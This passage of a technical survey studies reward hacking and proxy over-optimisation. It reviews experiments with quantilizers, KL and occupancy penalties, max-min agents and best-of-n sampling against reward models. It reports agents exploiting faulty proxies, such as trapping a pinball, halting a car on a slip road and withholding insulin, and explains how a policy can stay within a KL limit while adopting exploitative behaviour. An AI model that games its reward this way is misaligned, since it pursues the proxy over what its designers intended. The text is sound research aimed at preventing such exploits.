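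The exploits are also too easy to find. A corrupted tile or a rug is a few moves away, so any competent learner finds it, and a stronger one has no further exploits to find. Researchers therefore cannot use these environments to test whether exploits appear only above some level of ability, or whether a $q$ that is safe for a weak agent's ranking is still safe for a strong agent's. A language model may also recognise the trap from descriptions of the AI Safety Gridworlds in its training data.

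The designer of a small world also chooses how large the proxy's error is. On Everitt and colleagues' board, the corrupted tile looks only 0.1 better than a goal tile, so a quantilizer gives up almost no proxy reward by sampling from both. They suggest that CoastRunners is similar, because an agent that gave up the extra 20 per cent or so from circling could choose from many ways of winning. They expect exploits to have a much larger advantage in proxy reward where an agent can tamper with its own reward signal. A board whose rewards all lie between 0 and 1 cannot include the very large, very rare errors that distinguish a quantilizer from an agent with a KL penalty.

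## Control tasks, a video game and simulators with two reward functions

Outside a small gridworld, nobody can list every state, so a quantilizer has to learn the base distribution from samples. In 2019 Carey built three environments to test how well this works. Each adapts a standard task from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments, so that the proxy and true rewards differ.

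### Carey's three environments

In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb to a flag on the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel as far as it can without falling. Video Pinball is an Atari game in which a player can nudge the table so that the ball stays trapped between two bumpers and keeps scoring. Carey assumes the designer wants a high score without this trick.

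| | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Position, further right being better | Average forward lean at the ankle | Game score |
| True reward | −1 per step until the flag | Steps survived plus distance travelled | Game score minus $\lambda$ times the share of time the ball is trapped |
| Demonstrations | 901, by the experimenter | 3,835, by Carey and a student volunteer | 380, from a public dataset of Atari games |
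| Maximiser's algorithm | SARSA | PPO | Rainbow |
| Quantilizers' true reward against the maximiser's | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Quantilizers' true reward against the imitator's | Somewhat lower | Much higher at $q = 0.01$, otherwise similar | Somewhat lower |

To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrated runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$ and trained a neural network to imitate those runs by behavioural cloning. The imitator is the same kind of network trained on all the runs. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had two layers of 20 units, while Pinball needed a much larger one that takes the screen as input. Carey plots results for $q$ of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds each.

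The maximisers learned by trial and error from the proxy alone, and all three found an exploit. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the flag, since finishing would have ended the run and stopped the reward. The robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. It did outperform the maximiser, but in Mountain Car and Pinball the imitator outperformed both. In those two tasks, the protection came from staying close to human behaviour, and ranking the demonstrations added nothing.

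Mountain Car may show mild over-optimisation. As $q$ fell, the quantilizers' proxy reward rose, but their true reward was below the imitator's. The two rewards conflict near the flag, where a player who delays gains proxy reward and loses true reward. Delaying in the valley lowers both. Cloning error could also explain the result, because at $q = 0.01$ the network was trained on only nine runs.

### Why Pinball disappointed

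Quantilizing had the strongest theoretical support in Pinball, where Taylor's guarantee applies because the penalty for trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. In the other two tasks, the proxy can leave out benefits and losses of any size. However, quantilizing worked best in Hopper.

Taylor's guarantee improves at smaller $q$ only if selection raises the proxy reward, and in Pinball the proxy reward showed no clear trend as $q$ fell. The games were selected for their higher scores, but the networks trained on them did not reliably score higher, so quantilizing failed at the cloning stage, before exploits could have any effect.

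The small number of games probably explains much of this. Of 380 games, 38 remain at $q = 0.1$ and about four at $q = 0.01$. Carey trained each network on 10,000 batches of 512 examples, so at the smallest $q$ about five million training examples came from about four games. The network learns what the players did in the positions they met, but little about what to do once the ball goes somewhere new. Its mistakes then lead to more unfamiliar positions. Hopper also had only 38 runs left at $q = 0.01$, but there the network's input is a few joint angles and speeds instead of images.

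The 380 games are also too few to give a good estimate of how common the bumper trick is. Even if none of them contained it, its frequency among such players could be as high as 0.8 per cent, nearly as large as the smallest $q$.

Carey had expected the gain in Hopper, because the demonstrations with the most forward lean were also better runs. The two players produced all their runs in about four hours, or under four seconds per run, so most runs presumably ended in a quick fall. The imitator learned from those falls too, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ discarded most of them. The Hopper result thus shows that quantilizing can pick out competent behaviour with an imperfect proxy, but it is weaker evidence about how quantilizers handle exploits.

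Two details weaken the Hopper experiment further. The networks predict whether a player would push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, and the agent applies the average prediction instead of sampling from it. If players push forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the agent applies no force, which they may never have done, and the $1/q$ cap does not cover such actions.

The maximiser may also have been undertrained. Carey gives its training as 2,048 steps, which is very short if that was the whole of training (Rainbow had 50 million frames), but the figure may refer to the batch of experience that PPO commonly collects before each update. An untrained hopper also falls over, so a low true reward alone does not distinguish an exploit from incompetence. The maximiser's high proxy reward suggests an exploit, but training a second agent on the true reward would have shown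 whether the algorithm could learn to hop at all.

Carey made this check for Mountain Car, and chose SARSA because it learned the task from the true reward, whereas a deep Q-learner got stuck. Opryshko and colleagues' Oracle serves the same purpose in their simulated-robot tasks (Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah), but they did not run a quantilizer.

### Nine wrong rewards and stronger agents

Carey compared different kinds of agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead took maximisers of different strengths and asked what happened to the true reward as they became more capable. They used simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid, and wrote nine faulty proxies of three types:

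- *Misweighting*: the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
- *Ontological*: the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- *Scope*: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or time, such as speed only near a motorway junction.

They trained agents on each proxy and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

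| Environment | Type | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
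| COVID | Misweighting | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the nine cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call this change a *phase transition*. In the traffic task with speed as the proxy, small networks merged the controlled car into traffic, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road, the exploit described earlier. A designer who extrapolated from small agents alone would not have expected a problem.

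The networks were tiny by later standards, and the sizes at which their behaviour changed don't apply outside these simulators. But the study confirmed by experiment that a weak maximiser can look safe. It also showed that network size is only one measure of strength. In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although using larger networks did not lower it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

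An agent can also do well on a faulty proxy without exploiting it. When shooting was penalised in Riverraid, larger networks flew better, survived longer and so collected more points, the true reward. Some agents, however, found a bug that nobody had planted, which let them halt the plane at the start of the level and stay alive there.

In the glucose case, whether the agent appears to do worse depends on which reward the designer calls the true one. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, for a patient who cannot afford the safest option. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin pays for itself only if about every 4,200 units prevent one visit. The extra insulin prevented too few visits, so the true reward fell even though the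 patient was healthier. Later work with the same simulator swaps the two rewards. A fall in true reward shows that the agent pursued something other than the objective the designer chose, and that choice may be debatable.

The proxies were not obviously bad either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, early in training and again at the highest proxy reward. It was usually positive at both points, even where the true reward fell, but was negative in the merging task with speed as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation between the same two quantities under ordinary human driving, so the sign can depend on whose behaviour the designer samples.

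Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They gave a detector a *trusted policy*, usually a small network with acceptable results, and measured how far another policy's action probabilities were from the trusted policy's. In pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, the problematic one had the larger average distance 89 per cent of the time in one traffic task but only 45 per cent in the epidemic task, where guessing would give 50. The gap between the largest and smallest distances was larger for the problematic policy in 88 per cent of pairs in the epidemic task but only 57 per cent in another traffic task. How far a policy's actions differ from a trusted policy's is therefore an unreliable sign of how much harm it does.

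### Penalising actions or visited states

This matters for agents that optimise a proxy while staying near a base policy, because the usual penalty measures changes in action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with their penalty on visits to states and actions, using three of the simulators and a version of the tomato-watering gridworld, with these base policies:

- *Traffic*: a behavioural clone of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving.
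- *Epidemic*: a clone of hand-written strategies mixed with ones that governments actually used.
- *Glucose*: a clone of a PID controller, a simple feedback rule that the simulator's designers had tuned.
- *Tomatoes*: a policy trained on the true reward that acts at random a tenth of the time.

Small changes in action can add up to a large change in the states an agent visits. In an invented example, the base policy makes an irreversible mistake with probability 1 per cent at each step, and a new policy does so with probability 2 per cent. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.004 per step, but after 100 steps the new policy has made the mistake in 87 per cent of runs and the base policy in 63 per cent. In the glucose simulator, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin, so an agent gives slightly less insulin at each step and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy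 range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a very broad family based on action probabilities can rule this out in general. For any positive correlation below 1, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalised proxy but earns less true reward than the base policy. Their proof, much like the example, uses a policy that doubles a small probability of moving to a bad state and staying there.

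The algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), uses a network called a *discriminator* to tell the two policies apart. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best strength for each kind of penalty.

| Agent | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
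| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

All the penalties prevented the disaster in the first row. In glucose, penalising visits gained most of the available improvement, while penalising actions gained none. In traffic, the two kinds of penalty differed much less. In the epidemic, even the best penalty, on visits to states regardless of action, reached only −10.24, a fifth of the way from the base policy's score to that of the agent trained on the true reward. That agent's score shows only what this algorithm achieved, though Laidlaw and colleagues present it as an upper bound.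 In the tomato world, an agent that never saw the true reward beat the one trained on it.

The table overstates how well every penalised agent would do in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty strength by the true reward it achieved, which a designer would not know. Their theory gives a strength that depends on the correlation between the two rewards and is greatest when that correlation is close to zero. If a cautious designer had used this greatest strength for the chi-squared penalty on visits, the true rewards in Laidlaw and colleagues' full results would have been −1.85 thousand in traffic, −12.20 in the epidemic, −113.3 thousand in glucose and 7.99 in the tomato world. Compared with the base policy, this is a clear gain in traffic and the tomato world, no gain in the epidemic and a substantial loss in glucose.

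The loss in the glucose environment is odd, because a strong enough penalty should return the agent to the base policy, whose true reward was −72.6 thousand. The agent's true reward improved from −164.0 to −47.5 thousand as the penalty strength rose from 0.0005 to 0.01, but at 0.05 it was worse than the base policy's. Over-optimisation of the proxy cannot explain this. Perhaps errors in the estimated visits mattered more as the penalty grew. A benchmark should therefore include a very strong penalty as a check. If the agent does not then behave like the base policy, something is wrong with the training.

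### Training against the worst correlated reward

In April 2026, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* revisited these environments and found a fault in ORPO's estimates. In traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training, almost exactly the $2\ln 2$ of a network that always gives even odds. With many more training passes per round, the loss fell below 0.2, so the policies had been distinguishable. In the glucose and epidemic simulators, training the discriminator longer improved it little.

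The paper's own agent, as mentioned earlier, trains against the worst correlated reward. To see how it works, rescale the proxy $U$ and the true reward $V$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. If their correlation is $r$, then

$$V = rU + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $U$. An adversary may choose any such $Z$. If a new policy raises the average proxy reward by $\Delta_U$, the first term raises the true reward by $r\Delta_U$. The adversary can use only the part of the policy's change that the proxy does not account for, which has size $\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_U^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. The improvement in true reward is therefore at least

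$$r\,\Delta_U - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_U^2},$$

and the *max-min* agent maximises this quantity.

This bound is tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues'. In the earlier example of a text generator with three answers, it guarantees the quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ a true reward of at least 0.875 instead of 0.83, and the quantilizer earns 0.88. For the maximiser, the bound equals the true reward of 0.40.

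The bound also suggests an alternative to quantilizing. In a task with a single choice, the second term disappears if the agent raises or lowers each action's probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below average. A quantilizer has a sharp cut-off instead, and the adversary can exploit the difference. In the three-answer example, the quantilizer loses less than 0.003 as a result.

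The paper's experiments compare the max-min agent with the original ORPO and with ORPO given the better-trained discriminator. A *linear* max-min agent also knows which measured quantities make up the true reward's possible ingredients, but not their weights. These are the true rewards, on a different scale for traffic from the previous table:

| Agent | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
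|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – |

On the true reward, neither max-min agent is clearly best. Correcting the discriminator lowered ORPO's result in two environments. The max-min agent does better in the worst case. In the glucose environment, its worst-case reward was 1.7 standard deviations below the base policy's average, compared with 27.5 for ORPO and 8.8 for ORPO with the corrected discriminator. This advantage is partly expected, because the max-min agent trains on worst-case reward.

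In a second, more independent evaluation, the team drew 1,000 sets of reward weights for the traffic and epidemic simulators that gave a chosen correlation with the proxy, and scored the finished agents on all of them. The max-min agent had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Benchmark designers could borrow this method, because it tests an agent on many plausible true rewards instead of one that may happen to suit it.

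In the epidemic simulator, the true reward is the proxy reward minus a political cost that the proxy omits, so subtracting the true reward from the proxy gives that cost. It was 2.23 for ORPO, zero for the max-min agent and 3.97 for the linear max-min agent. The linear agent still earned the most true reward, because its gains on infections and restrictions outweighed its political cost. An agent that never incurs the political cost may be too cautious, so counting exploits cannot replace measuring the true reward.

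The team trained agents with nine values of the correlation $r$ that the agent assumes, and chose among them by worst-case reward, not by true reward. In the tomato world, however, they chose 0.4 although 0.2 had a better worst case over behaviour that the base policy covers (−0.72 against −1.37). The choice makes sense only if behaviour that the base policy doesn't cover counts very heavily, since the agent with 0.4 showed far less of it. That agent also had the highest true reward of the nine.

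Even the older results may be hard to reproduce. Laidlaw and colleagues report a true reward of 7.99 for ORPO in the tomato world at a penalty strength of 0.05. When the 2026 team ran ORPO at the same nominal strength, it earned 0.46. A gap this large suggests a difference in code or settings. A benchmark needs a published reference run for each agent, so that later users can check their own runs against it.

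The better discriminator also takes time. Training in the glucose simulator went from about 7 hours to 37 on one graphics card.

### Running a quantilizer in the simulators

None of these three simulator studies ran a quantilizer. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative, and their base policies would make one fairly easy to build. A researcher could sample runs from a base policy, rank them by proxy reward and train a policy to imitate the top fraction, as Carey did.

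A simulator removes Carey's shortage of data. To keep 1,000 runs at $q = 0.01$, the researcher must draw 100,000. Pan and colleagues' traffic runs last 270 steps, so 100,000 runs of that length take 27 million steps, less than three times what Laidlaw and colleagues used to train one traffic agent. The highest-scoring runs may score well by luck, especially in an epidemic simulation. Giving the runs in each group the same random seed and ranking them within the group would reduce this problem.

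The base policies themselves are less suitable, because they differ in how often they show the exploit:

- *Epidemic*: the base policy's proxy and true rewards are both −12.01, so its hidden cost is zero to two decimal places. By Taylor's guarantee, an exact quantilizer's hidden cost would then be close to zero at any reasonable $q$, and the test could not show which $q$ is too small.
- *Tomatoes*: the base policy earns 6.37 on the proxy and 5.96 in true reward, because its random actions sometimes take it to the sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. A quantilizer's hidden cost could be as high as 0.82 at $q = 0.5$ and 4.1 at $q = 0.1$, so over-optimisation is possible. The world is also small enough for a researcher to compute Kosoy's exact quantilal policy as a reference.
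- *Traffic*: human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, so the exploit is probably too rare to appear in a sample.
- *Glucose*: the exploit is a gradual shift towards less insulin. The runs with the lowest treatment costs may lean that way without reaching the extremes that the maximiser found, and only sampling would show how far they go.

In the traffic and epidemic simulators, the researcher can mix in a known share of runs from a maximiser that has found the exploit. Pan and colleagues' collection of trained policies could supply these runs, but their proportions would have to change. Of the 23 policies for merging with speed as the proxy, 7 are problematic, so choosing uniformly among all 23 would exploit the reward 30 per cent of the time. Giving those 7 a combined probability of 0.1 to 1 per cent would make the exploit rare enough for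 quantilizing to help, but common enough for a small $q$ to do harm.

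## Language models optimised against a reward model

Much of the work of building a base distribution is already done when the experimenter uses a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and can easily produce thousands of answers. The usual proxy is a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Scalable Soft Optimization* suggests testing quantilizing on language models, but warns that the true reward is harder to measure there than in an adapted video game. Human judgements are expensive, and tracing how quality changes as optimisation increases requires a great many of them.

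### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the people. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and declared its score the true reward. They call it the *gold* model.
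2. A GPT-3 language model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers. The gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred.
3. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. They optimised the language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected. In reinforcement learning, training updates the language model's weights to increase the proxy reward of its answers. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

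To compare runs, they measured how far the optimised policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial one by $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence in *nats* (units based on natural logarithms). These curves fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

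The initial policy scores 0 on average, and one unit of $R$ is a standard deviation of gold scores. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how fast optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy reward model.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $n \approx 1{,}400$, but the gain would not disappear until $n$ reached about 200 billion, so a best-of-n experiment may show only the start of the decline. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The formula for this curve can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

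Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it beyond that range, up to $n = 60{,}000$. The evidence for the exact shape of the other curve is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied that curve to methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

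Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$ for gold scores, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Larger networks did more harm in Pan and colleagues' simulators, and two sizes of language model are too few to rule out the same effect in text.

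Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

### Best-of-n compared with quantilizing

Best-of-n is close to a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. Suppose, as before, that the base distribution produces an exploit with probability $p$ and that every exploit outscores every honest answer. Best-of-n then returns an exploit unless all $n$ samples are honest, so its exploit probability is

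$$1 - (1-p)^n, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

for the quantilizer. With $p = 0.001$:

| $n = 1/q$ | Exploit, best-of-n | Exploit, quantilizer | KL, best-of-n | KL, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | just under 1% | 1% | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 5.91 | 6.91 |

The quantilizer's KL divergence is $\log(1/q)$, because it multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by $1/q$. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ when no two samples are the same or tie. When answers repeat, this formula is an upper bound. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for every $n$.

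Taylor's guarantee also covers best-of-n. An answer can win only if it is among the $n$ samples, and the expected number of times it appears there is $n$ times its base probability, so best-of-n cannot raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of $n$. Developers who use best-of-n with a modest $n$ therefore already have a quantilizer's protection.

For the same cap, a quantilizer achieves a higher average percentile by proxy reward than best-of-n. It chooses evenly from the top $1/n$ of answers, while best-of-n chooses an answer below that range about a third of the time and otherwise favours the highest-scoring answers. If $u$ is an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1, best-of-n multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. The average percentile of its choices is $n/(n+1)$, which a quantilizer matches at $q = 2/(n+1)$, where its cap is $(n+1)/2$. With $p = 0.001$, best-of-9 picks an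 exploit 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for the quantilizer with the same average percentile.

This can affect the true reward. In an invented example, the average true reward equals the proxy percentile up to 0.95, then falls linearly to 0 at a percentile of 1.

| $n = 1/q$ | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
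| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The quantilizer's curve peaks higher than that of best-of-n and falls more steeply. An experimenter who tested only one setting would therefore prefer the quantilizer at $n = 5$ but best-of-n at $n = 50$. The full curves are easy to obtain because a single pool of answers with both proxy and gold scores is enough to calculate the results of both methods at every setting. Quantilizing also needs no more samples than best-of-n in use, since once the experimenter knows the score that marks the top fraction $q$ for a prompt, drawing answers until one reaches it takes $1/q$ draws on average.

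### Limiting over-optimisation at sampling time

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* looks for the best point to stop optimising against a proxy reward. It contains a theorem that, under best-of-n, the average true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or reverses exactly once, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 40th and 90th percentiles of the proxy reward and above the 99.99th, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then averages 0.50 at $n = 1$, 0.67 at $n = 3$, 0.01 at $n = 100$ and almost 1 at $n = 100{,}000$. There is a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls with the proxy percentile, which is plausible for many reward models, but experimenters should check that it holds for theirs.

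The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point by solving

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$. The left-hand side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with $n$. The algorithm needs true rewards for a sample of answers, so in a benchmark it should get them from prompts that the final test doesn't use.

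It can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy reward}}$. This is the same as the imitator at $\lambda = 0$ and approaches ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ grows.

In the first of the paper's two tests of these methods, a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. The true reward equalled the proxy except in the top few per cent of answers, where a higher proxy meant a lower true reward. When only the top 5 per cent were reversed, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about $n = 50$ onwards. This design is useful for testing quantilizers because the experimenter sets both the size and the frequency of the flaw.

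The second experiment follows Gao and colleagues. Its gold model is AlpacaRM, trained on human preferences. Its proxies have 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, and tuning $\lambda$ found the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold score throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means no optimisation. A benchmark with proxies of varying quality would show whether a method can detect such cases without access to the gold scores.

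Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with two terms. The first is the shortfall from not having drawn a good answer, which shrinks roughly as $1/N$. The second is the possible loss from errors in the reward model, which grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the model's mean squared error on the base distribution. This second term arises because best-of-$N$ raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of $N$, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. By the same argument, a quantilizer's average error is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could therefore be off by an average of 0.2 on the chosen answers at $q = 0.25$, and by the whole scale at $q = 0.01$.

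Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, discards answers whose proxy reward $\hat r$ is below a threshold $\lambda$ (not the $\lambda$ of soft best-of-n) and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by $(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta$. The designer sets $\beta$, which determines $\lambda$. The method resembles a quantilizer with a ramp in place of the sharp cut-off. As with quantilizing, drawing more answers only makes the sampling more accurate, whereas in best-of-n every extra answer also adds optimisation.

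Huang and colleagues tested it on questions with checkable answers, so the true reward was whether the final answer was right. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-N used 8,192 answers.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
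| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than the unoptimised model, and pessimism prevented this loss. With the two strongest, best-of-N caused no such loss. The comparison is biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best $\beta$ but fix best-of-N at the largest $N$. Best-of-N might have done as well with a smaller $N$, so a benchmark should tune every method equally.

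### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the proxy comes from $M$ comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of $K$, the gain in gold reward is at most

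$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2aM)\}},$$

where $a$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies even to an agent that knows the gold rewards. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the agent knows nothing about the rest.

For a quantilizer, $K = \log(1/q)$, so lowering $q$ below about $1/(2aM)$ cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would justify a $q$ about ten times smaller. Since nobody knows $a$, the formula doesn't give a value for $q$. The formula also explains the height of the peak in gold reward better than the fall after it. In the proofs, the proxy that nearly reaches the ceiling is the ideal estimate from the data, and with that proxy the gold reward levels off as $K$ grows and never drops.

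Their experiment updates the gold-model design. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then found each proxy's peak gold score over best-of-n settings up to 8,192, using 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$. However, $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. Across all settings, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 94.7 and 99.2 per cent of the variance.

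The peak clearly grows slowly with the data, but the cause is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest a thousand. The proxies trained in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed only one update. Prompt variety and training length therefore both grew with $M$. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, going over the same data four times did not change the gold score at all. This is evidence against training length as the cause, though their proxies may have had more than one update even in a single pass.

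### What a KL limit permits

Developers more often train a language model against the reward model, with the KL penalty described earlier, than sample from the language model repeatedly. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. The model ended at a smaller divergence, but its gold score at any given divergence was no higher. They warn that other training settings might change this result.

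A KL limit is much looser than a quantilizer's cap. Suppose the base model produces some exploit in one transcript in a million, and three methods each have a KL divergence of 10 nats:

| Method | Greatest chance of the exploit |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 1/22{,}000$ | 2.2% |
| Best-of-60,000 | 5.8% |
| Any policy within the limit | 76% |

The last figure comes from a policy that uses its whole KL budget to make the exploit more likely. This is one reason policies with the same KL divergence can carry different risks. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

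Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is worse when the base model is an imitator. As described earlier, a careful imitator in a new situation gives some weight $w$ to the possibility that people will start to behave in a simple, reward-seeking way. If an agent adopts this behaviour, its KL divergence from the imitator is at most $\log(1/w)$, because the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least $w$ times the probability the agent gives it. This divergence comes from the switch alone, so it doesn't grow however long the agent continues. If $w = 1/22{,}000$, a KL budget of 10 nats would let the agent behave this way indefinitely.

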